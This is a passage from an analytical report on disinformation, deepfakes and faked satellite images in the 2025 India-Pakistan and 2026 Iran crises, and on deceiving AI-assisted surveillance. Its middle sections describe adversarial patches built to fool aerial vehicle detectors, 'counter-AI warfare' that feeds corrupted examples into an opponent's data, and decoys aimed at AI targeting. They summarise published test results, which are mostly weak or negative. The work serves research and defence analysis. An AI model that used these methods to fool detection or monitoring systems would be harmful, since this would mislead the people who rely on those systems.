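| Radiation is leaking in Pakistan | Hospital photographs from the Covid years, forged official letter | Pakistan |

A warning officer in Delhi should have worried most about the claims in the last two rows. India knew whether its navy had shelled Karachi, but it had no direct way of knowing whether General Asim Munir still commanded Pakistan's army. A rival that believed he had fallen would have to wonder who now controlled the nuclear weapons. The US State Department provided a good check when it announced that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had spoken with Munir on 9 May, since such a call would have been unlikely if Munir was under arrest.

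The radiation story appeared on the night of 12 May, two days after the ceasefire. Several large accounts posted it in nearly the same words around midnight, which Khan and colleagues take as a sign of coordination. The International Atomic Energy Agency said within days that it knew of no release from any Pakistani nuclear facility. If the same story had run on the morning of 10 May, with missiles landing near the National Command Authority, it would have been a claim that India had just hit Pakistan's nuclear weapons, and nobody could have disproved it for hours.

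### What television added

Indian news channels gave the fakes much of their reach. They aired the claims under "Breaking News" banners with military graphics and sirens, then posted the broadcasts online, where clips circulated again with the channels' logos. Outlets including Zee News and News18 India reported that there had been a coup in Pakistan and that Indian forces had captured Islamabad. ABP News, Republic World and others identified Qari Mohammad Iqbal, a seminary teacher killed by cross-border shelling in Poonch, as a terrorist killed by India. The Poonch police called these reports baseless.

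Pakistani channels, including Samaa TV and Dunya News, also ran unverified stories with reused footage. Pakistan's government lifted its long-standing ban on X at the start of the fighting, and Samaa presented the move as a way to counter India's narrative.

Some of the people spreading this material were open about it. Jaipur Dialogues, an Indian account with more than 460,000 followers, told readers to amplify any news that damaged Pakistan, "true or false", and to suppress anything that harmed India even if it was true. If partisans will post a clip of a burning port whether or not a port is burning, the clip's likelihood ratio is close to 1, meaning it provides almost no evidence either way.

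The study covered 437 false or misleading posts on X. Of these, 179 (about 41%) came from verified accounts, and only 73 (17%) carried a Community Note, the correction that X's users can attach to a post. The AI image of the ruined stadium never got one. The researchers found the posts by searching for hashtags and keywords from fact-checkers' reports, so the sample leans towards falsehoods that somebody had already caught, and the share of notes among all false posts may well have been lower. The figures also measure only exposure. The stadium picture's view count, for example, doesn't show how many viewers believed it.

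### How close the fakes came to mattering

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) has published two judgements on the crisis that look hard to reconcile. The nuclear analyst Matt Korda warned that strikes on nuclear-related sites, together with disinformation from third parties, "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis" in SIPRI's press release *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), issued the month after the fighting. A year later, Kristensen and Korda (2026) wrote in the SIPRI yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces* that both sides took "deliberate steps to keep the conflict at the conventional level".

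Korda put his name to both the warning and the later finding, and both can be true, because the warning concerned what might have happened and the finding concerned what the two governments did. Still, the emphasis has shifted. The yearbook's paragraph on the conflict mentions a lasting danger of rapid escalation and Indian strikes on bases that probably had nuclear missions, but it doesn't mention disinformation.

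Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, argues that AI-enabled disinformation "could easily have spiralled into an extended conflict", possibly including direct nuclear confrontation. He cites the volume of false stories on mainstream channels in India and Pakistan, and a remark by General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, that the armed forces had to devote substantial effort to countering them. A newspaper headline Wan cites put that effort at 15% of their time.

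Officers who spend part of a war correcting rumours have less time for warning. Their corrections also suggest that the Indian military recognised the rumours for what they were, which makes it less likely that they nearly caused a wider war. "Easily" is a strong word when nobody has identified the first step towards such a war.

McClafferty's interviews support a more moderate reading. Indian and Pakistani interviewees both told her that contradictory reports had made it hard to tell authentic sources from unreliable ones, and she writes that disinformation could accelerate inadvertent escalation, in which one side crosses a line it didn't know the other had drawn. But she found that inadvertent escalation did not happen, and that the two governments escalated mostly by deliberate choice. She considers the strike on Nur Khan the most significant risk. It was a real missile attack on a base,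 and Pakistan could have taken it for an attempt to cut off its nuclear command.

The morning after the strike, Pakistani officials also sent a confusing nuclear signal, with no forgery involved. The military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority. A few hours later Khawaja Asif, the defence minister who had responded to the invented Israeli threat in 2016, denied that any meeting was scheduled. Authenticating the recordings would not have helped an Indian analyst decide which official statement to believe.

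Two Indian politicians passed on fakes, though neither commanded any forces. Kiren Rijiju, a member of the national cabinet, posted the false report of an attack on Karachi, and Indu Tiwari, a state legislator, posted Turkish footage as the capture of a Pakistani pilot. Rijiju's post was risky because a rumour repeated by a cabinet minister resembles a government announcement. Pakistan might have read it as a statement of what India meant to do next, though there is no sign that it did. According to the press accounts that McClafferty collected, the American officials who intervened were reacting to intelligence about a missile launch and to the strike on Nur Khan, rather than to fakes.

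### An old picture of Bahrain

During the 2026 war of the United States and Israel against Iran, forgers turned to satellite images, which had a reputation for being hard to fake. Brady Africk, an open-source analyst, told the German broadcaster DW's *Fact check* (2026) that people assume satellite images are hard to forge because they are hard to capture. A satellite costs millions, but it produces an image file that anyone can edit. In Jervis's terms, the public went on treating the images as an index after they had become much easier to fake.

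States were faking satellite images before AI tools made it easy. In 2014 Russia released doctored satellite pictures after a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine. Symeon Papadopoulos, who researches media verification at the Greek institute CERTH, pointed out that few people know what a genuine satellite image looks like, so they will probably miss a small change.

The best-known example came from the Tehran Times, an English-language newspaper with links to the Iranian state. It posted two pictures on X, labelled as showing an American radar in Qatar before and after an Iranian drone destroyed it. The post drew more than 950,000 views.

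DW's fact-checkers first examined the "before" picture, which matched a Google Earth image of 10 February 2025, including the positions of the vehicles. Parked cars move every day, so an identical arrangement shows that two pictures come from the same satellite pass. The match also showed that the site was a US naval base in Manama, the capital of Bahrain, and that the newspaper had named the wrong country.

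The "after" picture showed the same kind of scene with AI-generated destruction. Buildings had changed shape between the two images in ways an explosion doesn't explain, lines that should have been straight were not, and new objects had appeared. An analysis by ImageWhisperer, an AI-detection tool, found that the debris repeated in patterns and that the damage did not fit the structure of the radar the image supposedly showed.

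Iran had in fact attacked this base. The New York Times published genuine satellite images from Planet Labs and Airbus that showed damage there. Someone who believed the fake would have been right, by luck, that Iran had hit an American base in the Gulf, while someone who took the debunking to mean that Iran had missed would have been wrong. A fake about a real event is harder to correct than a pure invention, because each correction has to concede that part of the story is true. The details matter most to a military analyst, because a destroyed radar leaves a gap in a warning system that a damaged building next to it would not.

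No official is known to have acted on the Tehran Times picture. American commanders knew the state of their own radars. Iran's leaders arguably had the most to lose from believing the picture, because a government with few good imaging satellites may have to judge its strikes partly from public pictures, and a fake that exaggerates the damage could persuade it that the next attack would meet less resistance. Korda raised a related worry in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), arguing that as some nuclear-armed states become more authoritarian, outsiders can no longer assume that their leaders will receive accurate data in a crisis. Iran has no nuclear weapons, but the same mechanism applies, because staff who are afraid to report bad news have good reason to forward the picture of the ruined radar.

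### Watermarks and impostors

Another picture on X purported to show oil fields burning in Qatar. It was easy to identify as fake because the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model, was still in the lower right-hand corner. The smoke was also the wrong shape for a fire seen from orbit. This fake also followed a real event, an Iranian missile strike on Qatar's gas facilities.

A watermark of this kind is strong evidence that an AI model produced or altered the picture, but its absence proves very little, because a forger can crop out a visible logo or use a model that adds no mark. Google also embeds an invisible watermark, called SynthID, which is harder to remove, but checking for it doesn't help with pictures from other companies' models. A watermarked picture may still show a real event. A newspaper might introduce a watermark by using an AI tool to sharpen a genuine but blurry photograph,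 or someone might paste a logo onto a real photograph to discredit it.

Detection software gives a graded score, which people can mistake for the probability that a picture is fake. ImageWhisperer rated the Qatar picture as likely AI-generated with 73% confidence, but the chance that the picture is fake depends, as with the warning sensor, on how common fakes are. If a detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine pictures, and one picture in ten is fake, a flagged picture has an even chance of being genuine. DW's fact-checkers recommended caution with such tools because of their known false positives, and used the score only alongside the logo, the smoke and a search for earlier copies.

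Some forgers imitated a real source instead of perfecting the picture. In January 2026, an account appeared on X in the name of MizarVision, a Shanghai company that analyses satellite imagery. The account gave its location as "Chinatown, Portland" and posted pictures watermarked with the company's stolen logo. One showed Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery in grainy black and white, with plumes rising from the tanks. The tanks were real and matched Google Earth, but the plumes were copies of one another, all showing almost the same moment of the explosion. MizarVision announced in February that it publishes only on the Chinese platforms Weibo and WeChat, and that every X account under its name was an impostor. The account is no longer on X.

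Impersonation of trusted sources is the more worrying development for intelligence staff. An analyst with forty pictures to sort before a briefing will often judge them by who sent them and look closely only at those from unknown sources. A crude fake with a trusted source's logo can therefore escape scrutiny.

### When the real pictures disappear

During the same war, many commercial satellite companies restricted public access to their high-resolution images. They had a sound reason, because a sharp, recent picture of an airbase can help a missile crew see which targets it missed, as well as showing journalists what happened. But the restrictions also removed the most direct way to check a suspected fake, which is to compare it with a later picture of the same place. DW described fabricated images as filling the gap.

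The Bahrain case shows how much fact-checkers depend on access to real satellite images. They could find the source of the "before" picture because Google Earth's archive of older images was still open to everyone. Measuring the true damage required new images, which Planet Labs and Airbus had. If the forger had worked from an unpublished image and the companies had released nothing, the checkers would have had only the odd-looking buildings as evidence of forgery, and AI models are getting better at generating realistic buildings.

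Normally, if a newspaper reports that a large radar has been destroyed and no satellite company publishes an image of the damage within a few days, the lack of images is evidence against the report. This stops being true once the companies withhold images of the whole region, because they would publish none whether or not the radar was still standing.

The United States loses little when access to commercial satellite imagery is restricted, because it has its own satellites. Journalists, independent analysts and the governments of smaller states lose a great deal, since the imagery had given them a source of information independent of the warring parties. Some of those governments have to decide whether to close their airspace, disperse their aircraft or join a war. Even a delay of a week or two would do most of the harm, because decisions in a crisis have usually been made by then.

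### Gabon and the video that was real

An older case, from Gabon, involved the opposite error of rejecting real footage as fake. In October 2018 President Ali Bongo fell ill on a visit to Saudi Arabia. His government gave out little information, and rumours spread that he was incapacitated or dead. At the New Year it released a video address in which his face looked stiff, he hardly blinked, and one arm barely moved. Some of his opponents declared the video a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a small group of soldiers seized the national radio station and announced that they were taking power. Loyal forces ended the attempt within hours.

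Bongo had suffered a stroke, which accounts for his stiffness, and later forensic tests found no sign of manipulation. He appeared in public again that year and stayed in office until another coup removed him in 2023.

The accusation that the video was fake added to the uncertainty in Gabon, but months of official secrecy had caused most of it. Writers on deepfakes often cite this as the case in which a false accusation of fakery nearly brought down a government, and the best-known version of that reading is Cahlan (2020), *How misinformation helped spark an attempted coup in Gabon*. The soldiers' own statement fits it a little less well. They complained that the address had reinforced doubts about the president's ability to do his job, which they could have concluded while believing the video was genuine. The video was real, and this is the only case here in which armed men demonstrably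 acted after watching disputed footage.

The same thing could happen between states. A leader recovering from surgery might record a message to reassure a rival that nothing has changed, only for the rival's analysts to suspect a fake because he doesn't blink. As synthetic video improves, a sincere leader can prove less by appearing on screen. Provenance standards are meant to restore the credibility of genuine recordings by attaching a verifiable record to them.

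### What experiments have found about belief

In *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) tested whether deepfakes change what people believe. They showed about 2,000 British adults a well-known deepfake in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some saw the complete video, which ends by revealing the trick, and others saw a version without the ending. About one viewer in six believed that Obama had used the words, and about a third weren't sure. Viewers who didn't see the reveal were about as likely to believe it but more likely to be unsure, and unsure viewers trusted news on social media less.

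Video may be no more persuasive than audio or text. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) presented Americans with an invented scandal about Senator Elizabeth Warren as a deepfake video, an audio clip or written text. Nearly half of those who saw the deepfake believed it, but about the same share believed the audio or the text. This is consistent with events in May 2025, when forgers with access to AI mostly used old footage of Gaza.

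People are also poor at spotting fakes when they try. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi, Schröter and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 studies and found that participants were right about 56% of the time, which is not reliably better than chance. Much of the material in those studies is several years old, and the models used to make fakes have improved since, so the figure probably overstates how well people can detect current fakes.

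In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) warned some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings did not make participants better at telling real videos from fake ones, but did make them more inclined to disbelieve videos in general, including genuine ones.

*Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* (Twomey, Ching, Aylett and colleagues, 2023) examined tweets about deepfakes during the first months of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and found people dismissing real footage from the war as fabricated. Because the study covered only tweets about deepfakes, it can't establish how common this reaction was among people who weren't tweeting about them.

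Warning people that a particular video is fake may not be enough either. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed participants a deepfake of a person confessing to wrongdoing and told some of them that it was fake. Many who believed the warning still let the confession affect their judgement of the person's guilt. Heuer's volunteers with the suicide notes behaved similarly. An intelligence officer who sees a video of a rival general ordering an attack, and then learns that the general never said it, may not fully return to the earlier estimate.

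Public figures can exploit general distrust by calling a true report fake. Legal scholars named the benefit they gain the *liar's dividend*. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this tactic on more than 15,000 Americans, using real scandals and politicians' false denials. Calling the report fake won back some support when the evidence was written, but not when participants could watch a video of the politician. Participants therefore still trusted video to some extent as an index, meaning evidence that is hard to fake. However, the experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before anyone with a phone could make convincing synthetic video.

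All of these participants were ordinary citizens judging domestic politics or minor wrongdoing, with nothing at stake and no second source to consult. Intelligence staff can compare a clip with intercepts and satellite images, which should make them harder to fool. But they also work under time pressure, and they are most ready to believe a clip that shows an attack being prepared.

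## Hiding forces and planting decoys against AI-assisted surveillance

Camouflage and decoys alter the scene in front of a satellite's camera, whereas a forger alters the picture afterward, so they can mislead even a government that owns the satellite and has good reason to trust its pictures. Armies have hidden equipment from aircraft since the First World War. Software now does much of the initial sorting of images, so an army that wants to hide has to avoid detection by both a model and an analyst, which make different mistakes.

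### How software finds a missile brigade, and how it loses one

Many kinds of sensor can pick up a missile brigade leaving its garrison. *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal 2019), an essay on what AI could do for concealment, lists sources that range from radar satellites to drone cameras and selfies on social media. A recognition model draws a box around each object in the pictures that resembles a launcher and gives it a confidence score, and the system reports the boxes that score above a set threshold. Fusion software then joins separate sightings into tracks by working out, for example, whether the vehicle in Tuesday's radar image is the one a camera caught on Monday. Finally, the system compares the result with the usual pattern and alerts an analyst if something has changed, such as when sheds that are normally full are empty.

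The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) sums up the near-term military use of AI as "find and fool". On this view, AI finds objects hidden in clutter better and much faster than people do, but is also easy to deceive.

One way to deceive AI-assisted surveillance is to change a vehicle's signature, which is everything sensors can detect about it, such as its shape, heat, radar echo and radio traffic. A canvas frame can give a launcher the outline of an ordinary lorry, and special coatings weaken its radar echo. But canvas doesn't cool the engine, so a disguise that works against a camera may fail against a heat sensor.

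Decoys cause surveillance systems to report forces that are not there. An inflatable launcher is cheap and may have the right shape from above. To pass closer inspection, it also needs a radar reflector, a heat source, some radio traffic and wheel tracks leading up to it, and each of these adds to the price.

Clutter makes fusion harder. If a satellite photographs ten identical launchers on three passes, there are about 13 trillion ways to join the thirty sightings into ten tracks. Adding ten good decoys raises that number to about 6 followed by 36 zeros. Software doesn't try every combination. It can discard those that would require a lorry to drive too fast, and it can quickly find the best match between two passes. For three or more passes, however, the problem is *NP-hard*, which means that no known method is sure to find the best match in a reasonable time once there are many vehicles.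 Analysts are also limited by time, since checking 500 alerts at five minutes each takes about 42 hours.

Routine activity defeats the final step, because the system only raises an alert when something departs from the normal pattern. If a brigade drives out every month, both software and analysts come to treat the movement as normal. In 1991 the American-led coalition wanted Iraq to expect a direct assault on Kuwait, including a landing from the sea, while its main force moved far inland to the west. Small Wars Journal's *Deception on the Transparent Battlefield* (2025) recounts that Iraqi observers noticed some of the real preparations, including fuel convoys, bridging equipment and new tent camps west of Kuwait. The deception still worked, because Iraqi leaders dismissed these as routine rotations or exercises.

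### Patterns computed to fool a detector

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In overhead imagery, the alteration is usually a printed patch. To design one, researchers paste a random pattern onto pictures of cars, measure a detector's confidence score for the cars, and use an algorithm to adjust the pattern's colours over many rounds to lower that score. A person still sees a car with a colourful patch on its roof.

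Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, ran one of the first outdoor tests of such attacks. They printed two kinds of patch, sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for car roofs and strips 3.2 metres long to lay on the ground around a car. They filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. The patches lowered the detector's average confidence in every setting, but the size of the drop varied widely. For the white car, it was 80% in a shaded side street and 25% in a sunny car park. The strips worked better than the roof sheets in digital tests but worse outdoors.

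Du and colleagues tested the patches under conditions that favored the attacker. They had full knowledge of the detector and designed the patches using pictures of the same street and car park where they tested them. A state trying to hide launchers from a rival's satellites would rarely know as much.

Patches did much worse in a harder test by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), most of whom worked at RAND, an American research organisation. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* describes how they fixed patches 1.2 metres square to the roof of a Jeep, laid others along its route through the Californian desert, and had a drone film it, mostly from about 120 metres. In digital images, the larger patch cut the score of a detector trained on aerial pictures of cars from 0.45 to zero on a standard accuracy scale from 0 to 1. But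 across 22 videos from the desert, the researchers could not find a single frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

Size is the most likely reason the printed patches failed. One patch was made using satellite images in which it would have spanned 48 metres of ground, forty times the width of the printed sheet. In a digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed the effect entirely. The printed patches did fool the detector in close-up phone pictures, so printing alone does not explain the failure. Training patches to withstand changes in size did not help, though Hartnett and colleagues cautioned that they had used models trained with limited resources and had not explored the conditions systematically.

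Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured the effect of height in simulation. Their decal succeeded in 69% of test images taken from 19 to 30 metres up, but only 4% of those from 50 to 63 metres. They also printed it, stuck it on die-cast model cars and photographed them from equivalent distances. None of the 21 attempts in the simulated range of heights worked. That sample is too small to show that printing ruined the decal, because the simulation predicted a success rate of about 12%, and 21 failures are consistent with a true rate of up to 13%. Model cars are also a poor guide to full-size vehicles outdoors.

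Digital tests can exaggerate the benefit of optimising a patch's pattern. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, found that an optimised roof patch cut a detector's accuracy from 56% to 6%. But a random pattern of the same size cut it to 20%, so most of the drop came from covering the roof. Their outdoor figures come from Du and colleagues, so the outdoor evidence is still one success and one failure.

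A hider faces further problems that these tests mostly left out:

- **Resolution.** In a satellite image with 30-centimetre pixels, a 1.2-metre sheet fills about sixteen pixels, which is too few to preserve an intricate pattern.
- **Unknown pictures.** Shrestha and colleagues found that a patch tailored to one picture erased 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch itself. A patch that had to work on every vehicle erased 6.5%. Nobody can tailor a patch to a picture that a satellite has yet to take.
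- **Other models.** Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which patches designed for one detector did poorly against another, and even against the next version of the same detector.
- **Other sensors.** Coloured ink does little to a radar echo or to the heat of an engine.
- **Retraining.** Once the finder has photographed a patch and worked out what it is, engineers can add it to the training images, and the patch may then help to identify the vehicle it was meant to hide.

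The detectors in the two outdoor tests were already several years old when the tests were run, so the results are weak evidence of how current image models would perform. Hartnett and colleagues made a point less likely to become outdated, that cheap ways to hide or fake a vehicle already exist. An adversarial patch is therefore worth using only if it works better than a simple cover such as a tarpaulin.

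### China's "counter-AI warfare"

Chinese officers have written about these methods, old and new, as a single subject, "counter-AI warfare". According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, the army newspaper PLA Daily recommended attacking data, algorithms and computing power at the same time.

One way to attack data is to fit a vehicle with coatings and emitters that imitate the radar, heat and visual signature of a different vehicle, and even its engine vibration. Another is to slip corrupted examples into an opponent's data. The Chinese writers suggest attacking algorithms with crafted inputs and unexpected manoeuvres that don't fit the patterns a model has learned. An army can attack computing power by destroying or hacking data centres, or by flooding the airwaves with so much noise that processing it ties up the opponent's computers.

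An exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, shows what officers hope to gain from decoys. One night the Blue side fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting had identified as Red artillery, and seemed to destroy it. But Red had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with what its commander called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of troops and units. Blue's guns gave away their own positions by firing. When Blue began to move them, the exercise controllers stopped the action and announced that it had already lost more than half of its firing units.

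This is the winning commander's explanation of a mock battle, and he gives no count of how many decoys the software accepted as real, so it is better evidence of what the Chinese army practises than of how well AI recognises guns. The decoys' second purpose, getting the enemy to reveal itself, also matters for strategic warning. If a fake launcher in a forest clearing draws a reconnaissance drone the next morning, the side that placed the launcher learns something about what its rival can see.

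Chinese officers expect opponents to use the same tricks on them. In August 2023 a drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. PLA Daily has warned commanders against depending on technology and urged them to practise overruling bad advice from their own software. Chinese companies advertise inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, and camouflage against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras. The advertisements are evidence of demand, but not reliable evidence that the products would fool an American satellite.

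### Decoys and surprise in Ukraine

Better evidence comes from Ukraine, where both sides watch each other constantly. In *The Future of Deception in War*, Ryan and Singer (2025) draw on several research visits there and report that Russia launches dozens of decoy drones almost every night to overload Ukrainian air defences and hide which drones are the real threat. The decoys work even when the defenders know that many of the drones are fake, as long as they can't tell which ones.

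In December 2024, before an attack near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. The Ukrainians then attacked somewhere else, where ground robots with machine guns, supported by drones, took a section of trench without any Ukrainian soldier crossing the line. Using loudspeakers this way is an old trick, and it deceived the soldiers who heard them rather than any software.

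The most important case for strategic warning is Ukraine's invasion of the Russian region of Kursk in August 2024. Valery Zaluzhny, formerly Ukraine's top commander, has said that surveillance creates a zone of "absolute death" 10 to 15 kilometres deep along the front. Ukraine still assembled an invasion force and surprised Russia. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine confined the planning to a few senior officers, spread the message that it could not attack before 2025, and moved units up under the pretence of training or exchanging equipment. Ukraine had raided the area before, and rumours that Russia might attack from there gave Ukrainian troops another innocent reason to be nearby. When the invasion began, Ukrainian jamming and air defences disrupted Russian surveillance and command.

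Hardly any of this required AI. Ryan and Singer explain the surprise with a maxim from a 1981 CIA study, that it is easier to strengthen what an opponent already believes than to change it. Russia already thought Ukraine was too weak to launch an attack. Because of the war, Russian analysts also expected to see Ukrainian units moving near the border, so the movements stood out far less than they would have in peacetime.

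### The case for the finders

In 1996 Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find, track and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. Ukraine's army still took Russia by surprise when it drove into Kursk in 2024, near the end of that period, but the expectation persists in debates about nuclear weapons. Lin quotes several examples in his review of Edward Geist's book. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, warned in 2021 that widespread sensors combined with big-data analysis were making mobile missiles and submarines vulnerable. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, wrote that AI could make the hunt for mobile nuclear arsenals "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the same possibility among the ways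 AI could undermine nuclear deterrence.

The finders' best argument is that a disguise has to fool every sensor pointed at it. Another of the CIA's maxims, which Ryan and Singer call Jones's Lemma, holds that deception gets harder as the victim gains more channels of information. Commercial satellites and cheap drones keep adding channels. Until recently nobody had enough analysts to look at all that material, but AI removes much of that limit. It can also learn a missile force's habits, such as which roads its launchers usually take, so a finder knows where to look first.

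### Geist's fog-of-war machines

Geist expects AI to help the hiders at least as much as the seekers. He and Blumenthal use the term "fog of war machines" for automated planners that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and the placement of real equipment so that a rival cannot make sense of its data. Insight Turkey lists other components from Geist's book, including fabricated signals intelligence and physical objects built to trick classifiers.

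His argument rests partly on the hider knowing more about its own forces than the finder does. A state hiding its launchers can photograph them in every season, build a detector, and test disguises against it until they work. The finder has to learn from a small number of distant sightings, some of which the hider may have staged. The hider can also add false signals to its genuine radio traffic, so the finder never gets a clean example.

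The other part is the difficulty of fusion. Each new sensor can rule out some false pictures of the battlefield, but it also adds computation, and in the hardest cases the computation grows too fast for any computer to keep up. Lin, who admires the book, notes that this mathematical result concerns the worst case, so ordinary cases may be manageable, and that a finder may need only an approximate answer. Geist and Blumenthal would reply that a hider can look for the bad cases, and that approximate methods depend on assumptions a deceiver can deliberately violate.

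RAND has since published a broader study with similar conclusions. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) examine hiding and finding as one of the four competitions, and recommend that the US military look for ways to use AI for deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the software they envisage, which would direct swarms of decoys and time troop movements for the gaps between satellite passes. They argue that even a superintelligent system could not analyse information it did not have. Geist is one of the study's seven authors, so it extends his view but does not independently confirm it.

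Neither side has decisive evidence. No government has publicly demonstrated a fog-of-war machine or the ability to track all of a rival's mobile missiles.

### Fifty launchers and one army

Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that AI will not affect deterrence uniformly. Comparing a missile force with an invasion force shows why.

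An attacker who wants to disarm a country with 50 mobile launchers has to find all of them. If the attacker has an independent 95% chance of locating each one, the chance of locating all 50 is about 8%. Raising the chance for each launcher to 99% brings the total to about 61%. The attacker must also be quick. An hour after a sighting, a launcher that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres, although roads and terrain narrow the search. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) makes both points and adds that even a low probability of a single weapon surviving might be enough to deter the attack. Missile submarines pose the same problem for networks of underwater drones, which would have to find every boat on patrol.

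However, assuming that each launcher is found independently understates the risk that an adversary will find them all. If every launcher uses the same camouflage net or follows the same timetable, finding one can expose the rest. A missile force is therefore safer if its units hide in different ways.

How much a country must spend on decoys also depends on how convincing they are. Nine decoys for each of 50 launchers would give the attacker 500 possible targets. But if the attacker's software can recognise 90% of the decoys, only 95 possible targets remain, and the country has wasted most of its decoy budget. Geist and Blumenthal acknowledge that, for this reason, commanders have often been reluctant to spend resources on deception, and that a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless.

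Adaptation has usually helped the hiders over time. When radar made bombers visible, air forces responded with jamming, clouds of metal strips and low flying. Lin finds it hard to believe that a nuclear state would watch its launchers become visible and do nothing. But a state can respond only to a threat it knows about. A finder who has learned to recognise the decoys has strong reason to keep that secret, and the hider may not find out until an attack. The CIA's maxims stress accurate feedback for the same reason. Hiders therefore have a larger advantage when the finder's methods are well known than against a secret breakthrough.

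An army massing for invasion is hard to hide because it needs tens of thousands of soldiers near a border for weeks, along with fuel, ammunition, bridges and field hospitals. An observer who misses 5% of its vehicles would still see the buildup. Before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia assembled its forces in view of commercial satellites and described the deployments as exercises. Analysts could see the tanks but disagreed about their purpose. Better recognition software would have counted the tanks more accurately, but it would not have settled that disagreement.

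The two cases also call for different kinds of deception. Ryan and Singer distinguish deception that makes the victim less certain from deception that makes the victim confident of something false. For a missile force, uncertainty is enough, because an attacker who doesn't know where the launchers are can't destroy them. An invader gains much less from uncertainty, since a neighbour that can't tell what is happening across the border may mobilise to be safe. The invader needs that neighbour to be sure of something false, for example that the troops are only there for an exercise. Iraq's leaders made this kind of mistake in 1991, when they were so sure of a direct assault on Kuwait that they dismissed signs of preparations farther west. Geist's machines are therefore much better suited to protecting a retaliatory force than to preparing a surprise invasion.

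Concealment can protect launchers, but Geist and Blumenthal warn of "a more jittery world" in which states feel less secure because they know their rivals are hiding things. If a government invited foreign observers to see that a missile brigade was back in its sheds, the observers would have to consider whether the launchers were inflatable decoys.

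## Corrupting the data and models that warning systems use

A missile brigade can leave its garrison in plain view and still go unnoticed if someone has tampered with the software that looks for it or the data used to train that software. Such tampering doesn't require physical decoys, but the attacker must be able to reach the software or its training data, and the ways to do so depend on what governments use AI for. Judging by public statements, they use AI more in intelligence analysis than in detecting missile launches.

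### Forecasting models in strategic warning

*Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) is a survey of the field for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. It is based on a review of recent research and interviews with officials, academics and companies in both countries.

Some of the models they found score each country's political instability, sometimes up to two years ahead. Others forecast the outcome of an expected event, such as an election, over weeks or months. A third group predicts where something will happen, such as where troops seen today will go next, usually a week ahead or less. Analysts have used this third group to study Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait. The long-range scores have the most obvious weakness, because they can repeat what most policymakers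 already know, such as that Niger is less stable than Denmark.

According to reports, the company Rhombus Power predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and an American military system called Raven Sentry predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. But Balakrishnan and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that no system could forecast such events consistently, and that intelligence agencies had not adopted the tools on a large scale. Their conclusion may be out of date, because AI models have improved a great deal since then. The two difficulties they stressed have probably changed less, because they have more to do with the subject than with the models.

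One difficulty in predicting wars is scarce data. Wars are rare and the records of them are patchy. Analysts can't treat an invasion as an extreme version of ordinary events, the way weather forecasters can treat a cyclone as an extreme version of an ordinary storm. Most collections of past conflicts hold dozens or hundreds of cases, but Balakrishnan and colleagues would like tens of thousands. The other difficulty is that individuals can be unpredictable. A leader may act on impulse or hide a decision from close advisers, and nobody would have thought to track the Tunisian fruit seller whose suicide set off the Arab Spring.

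They therefore recommend that analysts treat a model's output as another data point rather than as finished intelligence. An agency would run several models on different material and compare the results. If one model flagged the brigade's empty sheds and another found nothing odd in the local rail traffic, an analyst would have to work out why they differed.

Scarce data is also easier to corrupt. In a collection of fifty past crises, five false entries are a tenth of the evidence. The search for more data leads to sources that a rival can fill with false information. Balakrishnan and colleagues, for example, suggest using data from dating apps, which can reveal where troops are, but both sides in Ukraine have already used fake dating profiles to trick soldiers.

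### What nuclear early warning uses, and what it may use later

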